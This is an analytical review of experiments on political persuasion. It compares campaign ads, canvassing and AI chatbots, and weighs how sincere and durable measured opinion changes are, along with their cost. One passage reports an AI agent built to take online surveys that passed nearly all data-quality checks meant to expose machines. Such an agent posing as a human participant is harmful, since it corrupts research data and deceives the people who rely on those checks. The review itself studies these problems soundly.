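Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), ran the same experiment in each of 29 weeks of the 2016 US presidential campaign. The polling company YouGov supplied 1,000 or 2,000 American participants each week, about 34,000 in all. Some watched one or two current campaign advertisements, while the control group watched one for car insurance. Everyone then answered a short survey.

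Across 49 advertisements, the average effect on a candidate's rating was 0.049 on a scale from 1 to 5, equivalent to about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Stated vote choice moved by 0.7 percentage points, with an interval from roughly −0.7 to 2.1. Attack advertisements worked about as well as promotional ones, and effects did not clearly differ between battleground states and other states. But the researchers estimated that the true effects on vote choice had a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, so a few advertisements may have moved several voters in 100.

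In 2018 and 2020, Democratic and allied campaigns hired the company Swayable to test 617 video advertisements in 146 survey experiments with more than 500,000 respondents. Researchers later analyzed the whole archive, so selective publication can't have inflated the averages. The control groups watched public service announcements on topics such as texting while driving. The average advertisement shifted vote choice, on a scale from 0 to 100, by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race, 1.2 points in that year's races for lower offices, and 2.3 points in such races in 2018.

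These averages understate what a well-run campaign could achieve, because it would broadcast its best advertisement. The standard deviation (SD) of the advertisements' true effects was about half their average effect. The best of five typical advertisements should have an effect about 1.16 SDs above average, or roughly 1.1 points in the 2020 presidential race and 4 points in the 2018 races. Campaigns can't expect quite that much, since their tests will sometimes pick the wrong advertisement. They still need to test, because familiar theories about tone, emotion or the use of facts did not consistently predict which advertisements worked.

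### Campaign contact in ordinary life

Survey experiments record answers minutes after the message. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 40 existing field studies of mail, calls, canvassing and advertising with nine new studies of canvassing. Most of these studies measured the effect with later surveys, and some compared vote counts between precincts.

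Many people never open the door to a canvasser, which makes canvassing hard to study. In the new experiments, canvassers began every visit the same way and confirmed whom they were talking to before switching to either the persuasive script or an unrelated one. Both groups therefore consisted of people who had answered the door, so the difference in their outcomes estimates the effect per person reached.

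| Setting | Average effect (pp) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| The same, personal contact only, with the new studies | 0.58 | −0.50 to 1.66 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary elections | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
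| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

Kalla and Broockman estimate that campaign contact late in a general election persuades about one voter in 800, and at most one in 175. They describe the effects in primaries and ballot measures as clearly positive, but the evidence is firmer for ballot measures because the confidence interval for primaries includes zero.

Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) found a similarly small effect for digital advertisements in a field experiment with over 1.1 million impressions. They measured the effect on the Democratic vote share in each precinct, so they didn't have to rely on survey answers.

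### Why effects shrink near a general election

Kalla and Broockman offer two main reasons why campaign contact rarely changes votes in general elections. By the last weeks of a campaign, voters have had many chances to learn about the candidates from the news, so they are unlikely to learn anything they care about from another leaflet. Most voters also choose by party. Few Americans now hold views that conflict with their party's, so learning more about a candidate's policies usually gives them another reason to vote as they already would. This second reason doesn't apply to primaries, where the candidates share a party, or to ballot measures, which have no party label.

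The canvassing experiments support this explanation. Working America, the organization that ran them, raised support for its candidate in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary by about 11 percentage points. In Ohio in late summer 2016, its canvassers raised support for their Senate candidate by 0.12 SD, or about 6 percentage points, but hardly changed preferences for president. The effect on Senate support had disappeared by election day.

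In North Carolina that autumn, the canvassers had no detectable effect on the presidential race. They also left leaflets about other contests, which raised support for a candidate in a nonpartisan state Supreme Court race by 0.18 SD, or about 9 points. The same canvassers visited the same homes, so poor canvassing can't easily explain the presidential result.

Another possible explanation is saturation, meaning that one more message has no effect on a voter who has already received a hundred. This may apply to mail and television, but it fits canvassing less well, because most voters in the new studies had no other persuasive visit.

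Timing matters when choosing a benchmark for chatbots. Lin and colleagues ran their American experiment 61 to 75 days before the election and measured vote choice immediately after the chat. The closest match in the table is therefore the effect of earlier contact measured immediately, which is 2.13 percentage points, rather than the 0.13 for late contact. The bots raised stated votes for Harris by 2.1 points and for Trump by 1.4 points from before the chat to after it. These gains are far above the usual benchmark for campaign contact but no larger than the benchmark that matches the experiment's timing.

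### Doorstep conversations that changed attitudes

The same two political scientists, Broockman and Kalla, had earlier found that canvassing could have a large effect on prejudice. Their *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016) tested conversations of about ten minutes in South Florida, in which canvassers encouraged people to take the perspective of others. People in the comparison group talked with a canvasser about recycling, according to Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016).

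The conversations raised warmth towards transgender people by about 10 points on a feeling thermometer, usually scored from 0 to 100, and the improvement lasted at least three months. Pacific Standard's *A Chat on the Porch Reduces Transphobia* reports that support for a law against discrimination also rose. Broockman and Kalla cautioned that the method might not work on other prejudices, because attitudes towards transgender people may be less entrenched.

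This effect is about as large as the 9.4-point shift in British participants' policy views after nine minutes with a chatbot. The two outcomes differ too much to establish whether canvassers or chatbots are more persuasive, but the result shows that a canvasser can change attitudes substantially. The near-zero effects in general elections therefore reflect the difficulty of changing votes more than any lack of skill among canvassers. Anyone who compares a chatbot's effect on policy views with a canvasser's effect on votes will overestimate AI's advantage, because votes are harder to change.

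### Is a chatbot four times as persuasive as an advertisement?

Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, repeat a widely quoted comparison. The pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, "roughly four times" the average effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The studies behind such comparisons differ in almost every respect:

| | Chatbots, 2024 | Advertisements, 2016 | Advertisements, 2020 presidential race | Field studies, mostly before 2017 |
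|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Paid online participants | YouGov panel, weighted to match the public | Online respondents | Voters whom campaigns chose to contact |
| Outcome | Candidate preference, 0 to 100 | Favorability, 1 to 5, and vote choice | Likelihood of voting for a candidate, 0 to 10 | Mostly vote choice |
| Comparison | A bot for the rival | Car insurance advertisement | Public service announcement | Usually no contact or an unrelated message |
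| Attention | Six to eight minutes | One or two advertisements | One advertisement | From a glance at a leaflet to a conversation |
| Measured | At once | At once | At once | At once to weeks later |

The most important difference is who was counted. The 3.9-point effect was measured among people who preferred the other candidate, while the averages for advertisements include supporters, who have little room to move. Across the whole American sample, the groups that talked to the two opposing bots ended up 2.9 points apart. If the bots were equally persuasive, each moved the average participant by about 1.5 points and stated vote choice by about 1.3 percentage points.

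| Chatbot effect | Advertising effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9, opponents, candidate preference | 0.8, everyone, vote scale, 2020 | 4.9 |
| 1.5, everyone, candidate preference | 0.8, everyone, vote scale, 2020 | 1.8 |
| 1.3, everyone, stated vote choice | 0.7, everyone, stated vote choice, 2016 | 1.9 |
| 3.9, opponents, candidate preference | 1.0, opponents, favorability, 2016 | About 4 |

The last row uses Republicans' response to pro-Democratic advertisements, which Coppock and colleagues estimate at 0.039 on their five-point scale. The "four times" figure is therefore possible among opponents, but the interval for that advertising effect runs from about −0.8 to 2.7 points out of 100, so the true ratio could be below two or far above four. For the electorate as a whole, a ratio of about two is a better, though still rough, estimate.

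The ratio also depends on the race. The average advertisement for a lower office in 2018 had an effect of 2.3 points, larger than the average bot's effect on preference for president. Voters knew much less about the candidates in those races, so this doesn't show that advertisements are better than chatbots. In Canada and Poland, the gaps between bots were about 10 points, but they have no advertising benchmark because these advertising studies were all American.

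### A video and a chatbot in one experiment

Chen and colleagues avoided most of these problems by testing a video and chatbots in the same experiment. They ran two survey experiments, in August and November 2025, with 19,145 participants in all. In the August experiment, some participants considered whether illegal immigrants should pay in-state college tuition. They watched an unrelated video, watched a 43-second video of a person arguing for the policy, or chatted with one of four models that argued for it.

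The chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average and the video by 13.5, a ratio of about 1.5. On the full five-point scale, the effects were 0.57 and 0.42, a ratio of about 1.4. More people dropped out of the chats, but dropout was at most about 2 percent, too low to account for the 6.8-point gap.

The video's effect is about 17 times the 0.8-point effect of the average presidential advertisement in 2020, and the chatbots' 20.3-point effect is about 25 times as large. Nearly all of that difference between the chatbots and the advertisement comes from comparing an effect on opinions about a policy with an effect on the vote for president.

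The experiment tested only one video on immigration, so it can't show how chatbots compare with political videos in general. Advertisements in the Swayable archive were often 50 percent more effective than average. A video 50 percent more effective than this one would have matched the chatbots.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, which used Claude 3.5, found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. Chen and colleagues attribute the change in results to newer models. This is plausible, though the studies weren't designed to isolate the effect of the model's age.

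### Borrowing a result from an earlier sample

The August experiment also included a video against raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour. A technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues moved the affected participants into the control group. For the video's effect, they used the result from their earlier study, in which it had reduced support by 9.7 percentage points.

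The earlier participants were somewhat more Republican and older, so the researchers reweighted them to resemble the new sample. This method gives more weight to the kinds of people who are more common in the new sample. It then compares weighted averages:

effect = [sum of (weight × answer) ÷ sum of weights], video group − [the same], control group

Suppose the earlier sample was half Democratic and half Republican, and the video moved Democrats by 4 points and Republicans by 14. The average effect is 9 points. If the new sample is 70 percent Democratic, each earlier Democrat gets a weight of 0.7 ÷ 0.5, or 1.4, and each Republican gets 0.6. The weighted effect is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 14, or 7 points.

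In the study, reweighting lowered the video's estimated effect from 9.7 to 5.9 points. The chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, which is 1.4 times the original video estimate and 2.3 times the reweighted one.

The method works only if the weights account for every difference between the samples that affects how people respond to the video. Each kind of person in the new sample must also appear in the earlier one, and the video must work equally well on similar people in both studies. A change in the news about wages between the two surveys could make this last assumption false.

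Chen and colleagues used ten traits, including party, ideology, age and views on other policies. They left out the person's starting view on the minimum wage, which is probably the most important trait because it determines who can still be persuaded.

The adjustment is also surprisingly large, given that the samples differed by 0.42 points on the party scale. For party alone to explain the drop, the video's effect would have to shrink by about 9 percentage points with each step towards the Democrats. Several traits together could produce the drop with less extreme differences, but the 5.9 figure still depends heavily on the weighting. The reported standard error also fell by half, although unequal weights usually make an estimate less precise. The chatbots persuaded more than the video with either figure, but the immigration result is much better evidence of how much more.

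### Which models were most persuasive

Anthropic's models usually had the largest effects. In August, Claude Sonnet 4 came first on both immigration (22.4 points) and the minimum wage (15.9). Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was second on both. xAI's Grok 4 was last on immigration, at 18.8, but slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the minimum wage.

In November, the chatbots argued against each participant's view. Averaged over both issues, the effects were 18.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4. This ranking depends partly on how researchers score the answers. On the minimum wage, Claude had the largest share of people who changed sides but the third-largest effect on the full five-point scale, behind GPT-5 and Gemini.

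All the models were more persuasive when they argued for the liberal position. Claude's effect was 26.2 points when it argued for the liberal position and 11.8 when it argued for the conservative one. The audiences also differed, since only people who were conservative on an issue heard the liberal case. The gap may therefore reflect the audience rather than the models.

The ranking also does not show the large effect of the prompt. Chen and colleagues gave half of the chatbots a plain instruction to persuade and the other half the information prompt from the British policy experiments.

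| Model | Plain prompt (pp) | Information prompt (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4, August | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4, November | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The information prompt lowered GPT-4.1's effect by about a quarter and GPT-5's by almost half. In November, GPT-5 was the most persuasive model with the plain prompt and the least persuasive with the information prompt. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were practically equal when each was given its better prompt.

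The reason for the drop is uncertain. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 often urged people to take a specific step, such as calling their representative, and people changed their views more in conversations with such appeals. But a chatbot may suggest a phone call because the person is already changing their mind, so the appeal could be a result of persuasion. Citing sources and numbers had almost no association with persuasion. A technical fault prevented the researchers from recording the GPT-4.1 conversations, so nobody can examine them.

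### Per minute and per person

The 43-second video had an effect of 13.5 percentage points, or about 19 points per minute. Chen and colleagues ended chats after 500 seconds. A chat of that length with the average effect of 20.3 points would yield 2.4 points per minute. In the median chat, people read about 600 words and wrote about 70, which might take four minutes and would give about 5 points per minute. A chat with the average effect would have had to last about 65 seconds to match the video's rate.

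The per-minute figure is useful to a campaign that has a fixed amount of each voter's attention and many voters to reach. It can't be used to predict the effect of longer messages. At 19 points per minute, a six-minute video would persuade more than 100 percent of its audience, which is impossible. The first minute of a message probably persuades more people than the fifth, so measuring persuasion per minute makes short messages look more efficient.

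Because the chat takes longer than one video, a fairer comparison would use the extra time to show more videos. Two different videos would take less than a minute and a half, and they would match the chatbot if the second added 6.8 points, half as much as the first. Chen and colleagues did not test this. Coppock and colleagues caution that their experiments measure the effect of one more advertisement and can't show how the effects of a whole campaign add up.

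Among 1,000 people who complete each message, the chatbot would win about 203 supporters for the tuition policy, compared with about 135 for the video. This is the relevant comparison when people have already agreed to give either message their full attention.

A campaign deciding which message to offer also needs to know how many people will accept the offer. The video's effect is two-thirds of the chatbot's, so the video wins more supporters if fewer than two people finish the chat for every three who watch the video.

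## Whether recorded changes of mind are sincere and lasting

Apart from the signatures and donations, nearly every effect so far was measured by having people move a slider or pick a candidate minutes after a conversation ended. People can change those answers without changing their opinions, and a real change of opinion can wear off before they vote.

Random assignment cancels errors that push both groups' answers the same way. Other errors distort the estimate, and not all of them make persuasion look stronger:

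| What goes wrong | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Participants give the answer they think the researchers want | Inflates it |
| Participants concede a few points out of politeness | Inflates it |
| Participants stick to their first answer to look consistent | Shrinks it |
| Participants answer carelessly | Shrinks it |
| Software answers in place of people | Either |
| Different kinds of people drop out of each group | Either |
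| Only the treated group spends time thinking about the subject | Either |

### Pleasing the researchers

For a demand effect to occur, participants have to work out which result the researchers want and be willing to supply it. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tried to bring this about. They repeated five published experiments with over 12,000 people and told randomly chosen participants the hypothesis in advance. One experiment asked which of two news items people would rather read. Some participants learned that the researchers expected them to prefer outlets friendly to their own party, while others learned that the researchers expected the opposite. The test compares two treatment effects:

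demand effect = (treated − control, among people told the hypothesis) − (treated − control, among people not told)

Mummolo and Peterson found that telling people the hypothesis made no clear difference to their answers. In the one borderline case, people who knew the hypothesis were less likely to give answers that supported it. When the researchers also offered 25 cents for supportive answers, demand effects appeared in some experiments, but there was still no detectable effect on average.

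This is reassuring, but many participants never took in what they had been told. Without being told the hypothesis, 33 percent picked it from a list afterwards. In the first survey, a full explanation raised that share by only 14 to 19 percentage points. Suppose knowing the hypothesis shifts a person's answer by 5 points. If the explanation informs an additional 19 percent of participants, the average answer shifts by only about 1 point, which is easy to miss.

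According to the blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a critic named Sood attributes the whole result to inattention. That seems too strong, because four of the five experiments reproduced the published treatment effects, so participants were reading closely enough to respond to the treatments. Mummolo and Peterson themselves say inattention may help protect surveys from demand effects.

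A chatbot study probably has less of this protection. The bot argues for one answer for several minutes before participants are asked the same question again, so almost every participant could tell which answer it was meant to move them towards. Mummolo and Peterson also point out that online experiments lack the researcher whose manner gives away the aim in a laboratory, but a chatbot, like that researcher, responds to the participant. It is still unclear whether participants who recognise the aim would change their answers to oblige.

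Experimental economists can estimate bounds on how much participants change their answers to please researchers, an effect called experimenter demand. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017) deliberately induced demand in eleven laboratory games with around 19,000 participants. If researchers ask one group to aim high and another to aim low, an answer free of demand should lie between the two groups' answers. Mummolo and Peterson describe the effects found as modest. A later review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), concludes that demand has limited potential impact and that good design usually addresses it. The same method would suit a persuasion study. Before the final question, researchers could randomly assign participants to be told either that the chat was expected to win people over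 or that it was expected to put them off.

The best evidence on whether chatbots sincerely changed people's minds comes from Canada and Poland, where some bots had to argue without facts. These bots had the same goal and number of rounds as the ordinary bots, and participants could tell just as easily which candidate they favored. If people had changed their ratings mainly to please someone, the bots without facts should have done about as well. Instead, they had less than half the effect in Canada and less than a quarter in Poland. If the wish to please was equally strong with both kinds of bot, it can explain at most those fractions of the ordinary bots' effects, even if it accounts for the entire effect of the bots without facts. That assumption could be wrong, since a person who has just read several statistics may feel more obliged to concede than one who has read an analogy.

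Comparing people who talked to bots supporting opposing candidates doesn't remove demand effects. Participants who gave the answer they thought was expected would report moving towards the candidate their bot supported, so the comparison would add the two false shifts together, just as it does real ones.

### Politeness and consistency

A participant may also report a shift of a few points out of politeness to the chat partner. The reverse-scored question in the British experiments and the unchanged views on cannabis in Massachusetts are evidence against this, as is the expert contest. People presumably feel more obliged to be polite to a person, and participants found the full-speed AI less humanlike than the slowed version. Politeness should therefore have helped the human persuaders, but they lost.

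The desire to stay consistent mostly makes people harder to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues had participants explain their view in writing before the chat, and Lin and colleagues asked for two written answers. Someone who has just defended a position may be reluctant to abandon it ten minutes later. Clifford and colleagues found little sign that asking a question twice distorts effects, but *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* notes that their finding rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly practiced survey-takers. The desire to stay consistent can also inflate an effect. A participant who has repeatedly typed "good point" during the chat may feel obliged to change their rating to match.

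### Careless answers

People who answer at random do so in both groups, so they dilute the effect:

measured effect = (1 − careless share) × effect among attentive people

If 10 percent of respondents answer carelessly, a true effect of 3 points appears as 2.7. Carelessness also adds noise, but it can't create a difference between randomly assigned groups except by chance.

In the American experiment, 65 of the 2,306 participants failed an attention check. Excluding them raised the gap in candidate preference from 2.90 to 2.98 points, as expected if the chat had no effect on them (2.98 × 2,241 ÷ 2,306 = 2.90). The gaps in stated vote choice and turnout intention changed by less than 0.1 points, but removing so few people could not have changed any of the results much.

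One question is a weak screen for careless answers, but comparing people's first and second answers provides a better one. The regression explained 94 percent of the variation in second answers, and first answers accounted for nearly all of that. If 10 percent of people had placed the slider at random the second time, the regression could have explained only about 85 percent. The actual figure is consistent with up to about 4 percent doing so. This check would miss anyone who carelessly dragged the slider to the same end both times.

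The timing of attention checks also matters. Hackenburg and colleagues put their attention check and a short writing test before the chat. Removing people who fail a check given after the chat could bias the comparison, because a dull or irritating conversation may itself make people inattentive.

### Software in the panel

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that takes surveys and passed 99.8 percent of data-quality checks, including logic puzzles and questions designed to expose machines.

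Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing one survey's checks is much easier than operating unnoticed in a managed panel. Companies such as Prolific track each account's identity, devices and behavior over many surveys. They also complain that Westwood withheld the code, so nobody else can test the agent. One co-author of the reply works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood rejected the reply. The objection about panels is still a good one, because Westwood showed what an agent can do but didn't measure how many are taking surveys. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a newer study that found no such infiltration yet, though two of its authors work for Prolific.

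Human fraud may be a larger problem than bots for now. Litman, a researcher quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, found that apparent bots are often people abroad who speak little English and want the payment. Such people would barely follow a political argument, so including them would shrink the measured persuasive effect.

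Software agents posing as participants could inflate the measured effect. In Shanghai AI Lab's comparison, language models playing voters were much easier to persuade than people. Suppose a chatbot moves people by 3 points, but 5 percent of the participants are agents that move by 30. The measured effect is then 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 30, or about 4.4 points. If the agents never change their opinions, it is about 2.9 points. The American election experiment took place in summer 2024, more than a year before Westwood's paper, so software agents are a greater worry for the studies of 2025 and 2026.

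### Who leaves, and what the others experience

If both groups lose the same share of people, the effect for everyone who started is a weighted average:

effect for everyone = (1 − share lost) × effect among those who stayed + share lost × effect among those who left

In Canada, 9.7 percent of participants left the study, and the gap among those who stayed was 10.0 points. The gap for everyone would be 9.0 points if the bots would have had no effect on those who left, and about 8 points if the bots would have moved them 10 points in the opposite direction.

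Dropout is a more serious problem when different kinds of people leave each group, but adjusting for participants' first answers removes much of the resulting bias. Some bias remains when, among people who gave the same first answer, those who would have resisted persuasion most drop out. In the expert contest, between 3.5 and 5.0 percent of participants left after the researchers matched them with a partner.

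Treated and control groups can also spend their time on different things. In the British experiments, treated participants thought about a policy for nine minutes while most of the control group chatted about something else, so part of the measured effect may come simply from thinking about the policy. This is less of a problem in comparisons between opposing bots, or between AI and human persuaders, because everyone discusses politics.

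### How much survives

A follow-up survey weeks later avoids some of these problems, because participants are no longer talking to the model and many will have forgotten which position it argued for. The later effect is also more useful to measure, since elections usually come some time after a conversation.

The simplest calculation is a ratio:

surviving share = effect at follow-up ÷ immediate effect

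The share of a persuasive effect that lasts should be calculated by comparing the immediate and later effects in the same people. Suppose the immediate effect was 9 points in the whole sample but 12 points among those who returned for the follow-up, and 4 points remain among those who returned. The lasting share is 4 divided by 12, or 33 percent. Dividing by 9 would give 44 percent, which is too high for this group. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the same people for the GPT-4o conversations in their first experiment. After a month, 36 percent of the effect remained for one set of conversations and 42 percent for the other.

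People who return for a follow-up survey may be more conscientious or more interested in politics than those who don't, and their new opinions may last for a longer or shorter time as a result. In the American election experiment, 16 percent did not return. The return rate was similar for both bots, so dropout is less likely to bias the comparison between them, but the people who returned may still not be typical of all participants.

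Lin and colleagues did not use the simple ratio as their main measure. They fitted a regression across individuals:

change by follow-up = a + s × immediate change + c × first answer + error

Here, s is the fraction of each person's immediate change that remains at follow-up. They argue that when the original effect is small, estimating s by regression detects persistence more reliably than comparing the randomized groups at follow-up. In their simulations, the regression detected persistence in 85 percent of scenarios, while the group comparison detected an effect in 41 percent. For candidate preference, s was 0.34 (interval 0.23 to 0.44).

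But s can be well above zero when nobody has been persuaded. A person whose settled view is 70 might slip on the first answer and give 64, then 70, then 70 at follow-up. The immediate and later changes are both 6 points, as if persuasion had lasted fully. If they slip on the second answer instead, they might give 70, 76 and 70, so the immediate change is 6 points and the later one is 0. With equal numbers of both slips, s is about 0.5. Adjusting for the first answer barely helps when the slips are small compared with the differences between people.

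A slip in the first answer can make both the second and third answers differ from it. Lin and colleagues consider it very unlikely that anything could shift the later two answers but not the first, since only an eight-minute chat separated the first two, and their simulations did not include such slips. If a third of the variation in immediate changes were noise of this kind, the share of the change that survived would appear to be 34 percent when it was really 26 percent.

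Comparing the two randomized groups at follow-up avoids this problem but is much less precise. The last column, for stated votes, divides the follow-up gap by the immediate gap in the full sample:

| Outcome, United States | Regression | Regression, assuming no lasting change in non-returners | Comparison of randomized groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate preference | 34% | 25% | 26% |
| Turnout intention, Harris supporters | 39% | 27% | 42% |
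| Turnout intention, Trump supporters | 44% | 27% | 36% |
| Stated vote for Harris | 50% | 37% | 97% |
| Stated vote for Trump | 63% | 43% | 2% |

How long the effects on stated votes appear to last depends heavily on the method. Nearly two-thirds of the effect on votes for Trump lasted according to the regression, but almost none did according to the randomized comparison, in which the effect on votes for Harris hardly faded. The randomized estimates are imprecise. The gap was 3.0 percentage points for Harris (interval 0.4 to 5.5) and 0.0 for Trump (−2.6 to 2.6), and none of the other follow-up gaps in the last column was clearly different from zero. The supplement also gives a coefficient of 0.72 for candidate preference without the adjustment for first answers, but this is probably a copying error, because the same number and interval appear for a different analysis.

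The middle column also suggests that the people who did not return had initially changed more, or more erratically, than the others. If their immediate changes had been typical, counting them as zero would have cut the 34 percent to about 29, but it fell to 25.

The debriefing, which revealed that the bots had been trying to persuade people, may have made the effects fade faster than a campaign's would.

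### Ten months later

The expert contest had the longest follow-up. In September 2026, the researchers contacted everyone again, and 2,782 people from the three policy experiments responded, about 69 percent. Five to ten months had passed since their conversations, with a median of ten.

| Study | Outcome | Time since the chat | Immediate effect (points) | Effect left (points) | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
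| US election | Candidate preference | Over a month | 2.9 | 0.7 to 1.0 | 25% to 34% |
| British policies, GPT-4o | Policy attitude | One month | – | – | 36% to 42% |
| Expert contest, AI | Policy attitude | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 | 1.9 | 14% |
| Expert contest, humans | Policy attitude | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5% |

At follow-up, AI's remaining effect was small but distinguishable from zero (interval 0.4 to 3.3), while the human effect was not (−1.1 to 1.9). AI's lead over humans had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. These results don't establish that AI's arguments last longer, because the interval for humans is consistent with up to a quarter of their original effect surviving. Return rates did not differ between the two groups, and AI's lead remained after the researchers accounted for selective return. They had not preregistered the follow-up.

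*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* argues that effects lasting for months are hard to explain by inattention or by a wish to tell researchers what they want to hear. Inattention is a poor explanation anyway, because it shrinks effects. The argument about pleasing researchers is persuasive for the 1.9 points that lasted. To fake them, participants would have had to remember which side a stranger had argued many months earlier, often after discussing several other issues, and still want to please the researchers. Participants who were merely reporting the side they had heard should also have done so after conversations with humans, but little or nothing remained of the human persuaders' effect.

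Some people may still have remembered their own last answer and repeated it. Mummolo and Peterson mention a study by Druckman and Leeper that guarded against this by asking the main question only in the final survey. Lin and colleagues ran a related test of whether the effect lasted longer among people who remembered anything about the chat. It may have lasted longer in that group, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

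The argument does not extend to the 11 points that disappeared, because we can't tell from the follow-up how many of them were sincere. If only sincere change can last, the follow-up result fits each of the following cases equally well. If all 12.9 points of the immediate effect were sincere, 15 percent of the sincere change survived. If 6 points were insincere, 28 percent of the remaining 6.9 survived. If 11 points were insincere, all of the remaining 1.9 survived.

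A change of mind can be sincere and still fade, because people forget arguments and hear new ones from the other side. In the fundraising experiment, people gave up real money after talking with the AI, which they would hardly do just to be agreeable. When participants had a new £1 to divide about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how they divided it. Kalla and Broockman also found that the early effects of ordinary campaign contact had vanished when researchers measured them again. A better test of sincerity would have an apparently unconnected organization ask the question a day after the chat, when people have had little time to forget but have nobody to please.

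### What is left on polling day

If an effect loses a constant proportion of its size each day, its later value depends on its half-life, the time it takes to halve:

effect on polling day = immediate effect × ½^(days until polling ÷ half-life)

The American result implies a half-life of about 26 days, if 34 percent was left after the 41 days that a referee of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* mentions. The AI result in the expert contest implies about 109 days, although its interval allows anything from 60 to 153. Stated votes for Harris rose by about 2 percentage points after a chat with her bot, or 20 votes per 1,000 conversations. If nobody talks to the bot again, this many of the 20 remain:

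| Days until polling | Half-life of 26 days | Half-life of 109 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 7 | 17 | 19 |
| 30 | 9 | 17 |
| 60 | 4 | 14 |
| 180 | 0.2 | 6 |
| 300 | 0 | 3 |

Neither rate fits all the evidence. At the faster rate, none of the effect would remain after ten months, but 14 percent remained in the contest. The slower rate implies that 83 percent would remain after one month, when Hackenburg and colleagues found about 40 percent. More likely, over half of the effect disappears within weeks and the rest fades slowly. A curve that passes through 39 percent at one month and 15 percent at ten months gives about 7 votes at 60 days. This estimate assumes that effects on candidate choice fade at the same rate as effects on policy opinions, but they could fade faster in a campaign where the other side keeps replying.

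Repeating a message may make its effects last a little longer. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, a study of climate messages with 2,588 people, compared one message with three and followed the effects for up to ten weeks. Repetition made the effects more durable, but only in the short term.

A campaign could also hold its conversations in the last week, so that little of the effect would fade before the vote. But Kalla and Broockman found that contact in the last two months of a general election changes almost no votes, so the immediate effect might be smaller than 20. Early voting would ease this conflict, since a person who fills in a postal ballot on the evening of the conversation has no time to change their mind back before voting.

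## Field experiments and how often persuasion reaches people

Messages persuade more people in experiments than in ordinary life. In *Reconciling Conflicting Results Derived from Experimental and Survey Studies of Attitude Change* (1959), the psychologist Carl Hovland wrote that experiments often changed the opinions of a third to a half of the audience, while a survey of voters suggested that an election campaign had changed only about 5 percent. Hovland thought both results could be right. An experimenter has a captive audience, picks an issue on which opinions can change and measures them soon afterward. A party or newspaper reaches mostly people who chose to listen, and many of them already agree with it.

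The political scientist John Zaller later described persuasion as two steps: a person has to receive a message and then accept it. For a single message, that gives a simple formula:

people persuaded = people targeted × share who receive the message × share of receivers who accept it

Most experiments on chatbots set the middle term close to 1 by paying people to have the conversation.

### What it costs to start a conversation

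Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated both steps in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In two survey experiments with about 10,400 people, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet were roughly as persuasive as videos of people making the same case. In the first experiment, both the chatbot and a teacher's three-minute video raised support for in-state tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later.

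The researchers then tried to get people outside a survey to talk to the chatbot. They advertised it on Meta's social networks, first offering nothing and then $1 for a conversation. They also calculated the cost of a conversation on Prolific. To estimate the cost per person persuaded, they assumed that every conversation had the lasting 5-point effect.

| Method | Cost of one conversation or view | Assumed effect (pp) | Cost per person persuaded |
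|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, no payment | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement, $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| YouTube video that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

The journal version, which appeared in 2026, gives almost the same range for chatbots, $48 to $75, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

These costs depend on what counts as receiving the message. The $1 offer produced 102 conversations in which the person typed at least one message, but only 73 in which they typed two or more. Counting only the 73 raises the cost from $53 to about $73. In the survey experiments, the median participant took four turns.

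The comparison with video depends even more on the assumptions. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's survey effect would survive on YouTube. The median answer was 14 percent, but the researchers used the lowest answer, 1 percent, because campaign effects are often tiny and experts tend to overestimate them. They assumed that the chatbot's whole effect would survive. At 14 percent, the video would cost about $7 per person persuaded, and if the chatbot's effect shrank by the same proportion, its cost would rise to between $340 and $530. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, and their transcripts suggest that people on Prolific were easier to engage or persuade than people on Meta.

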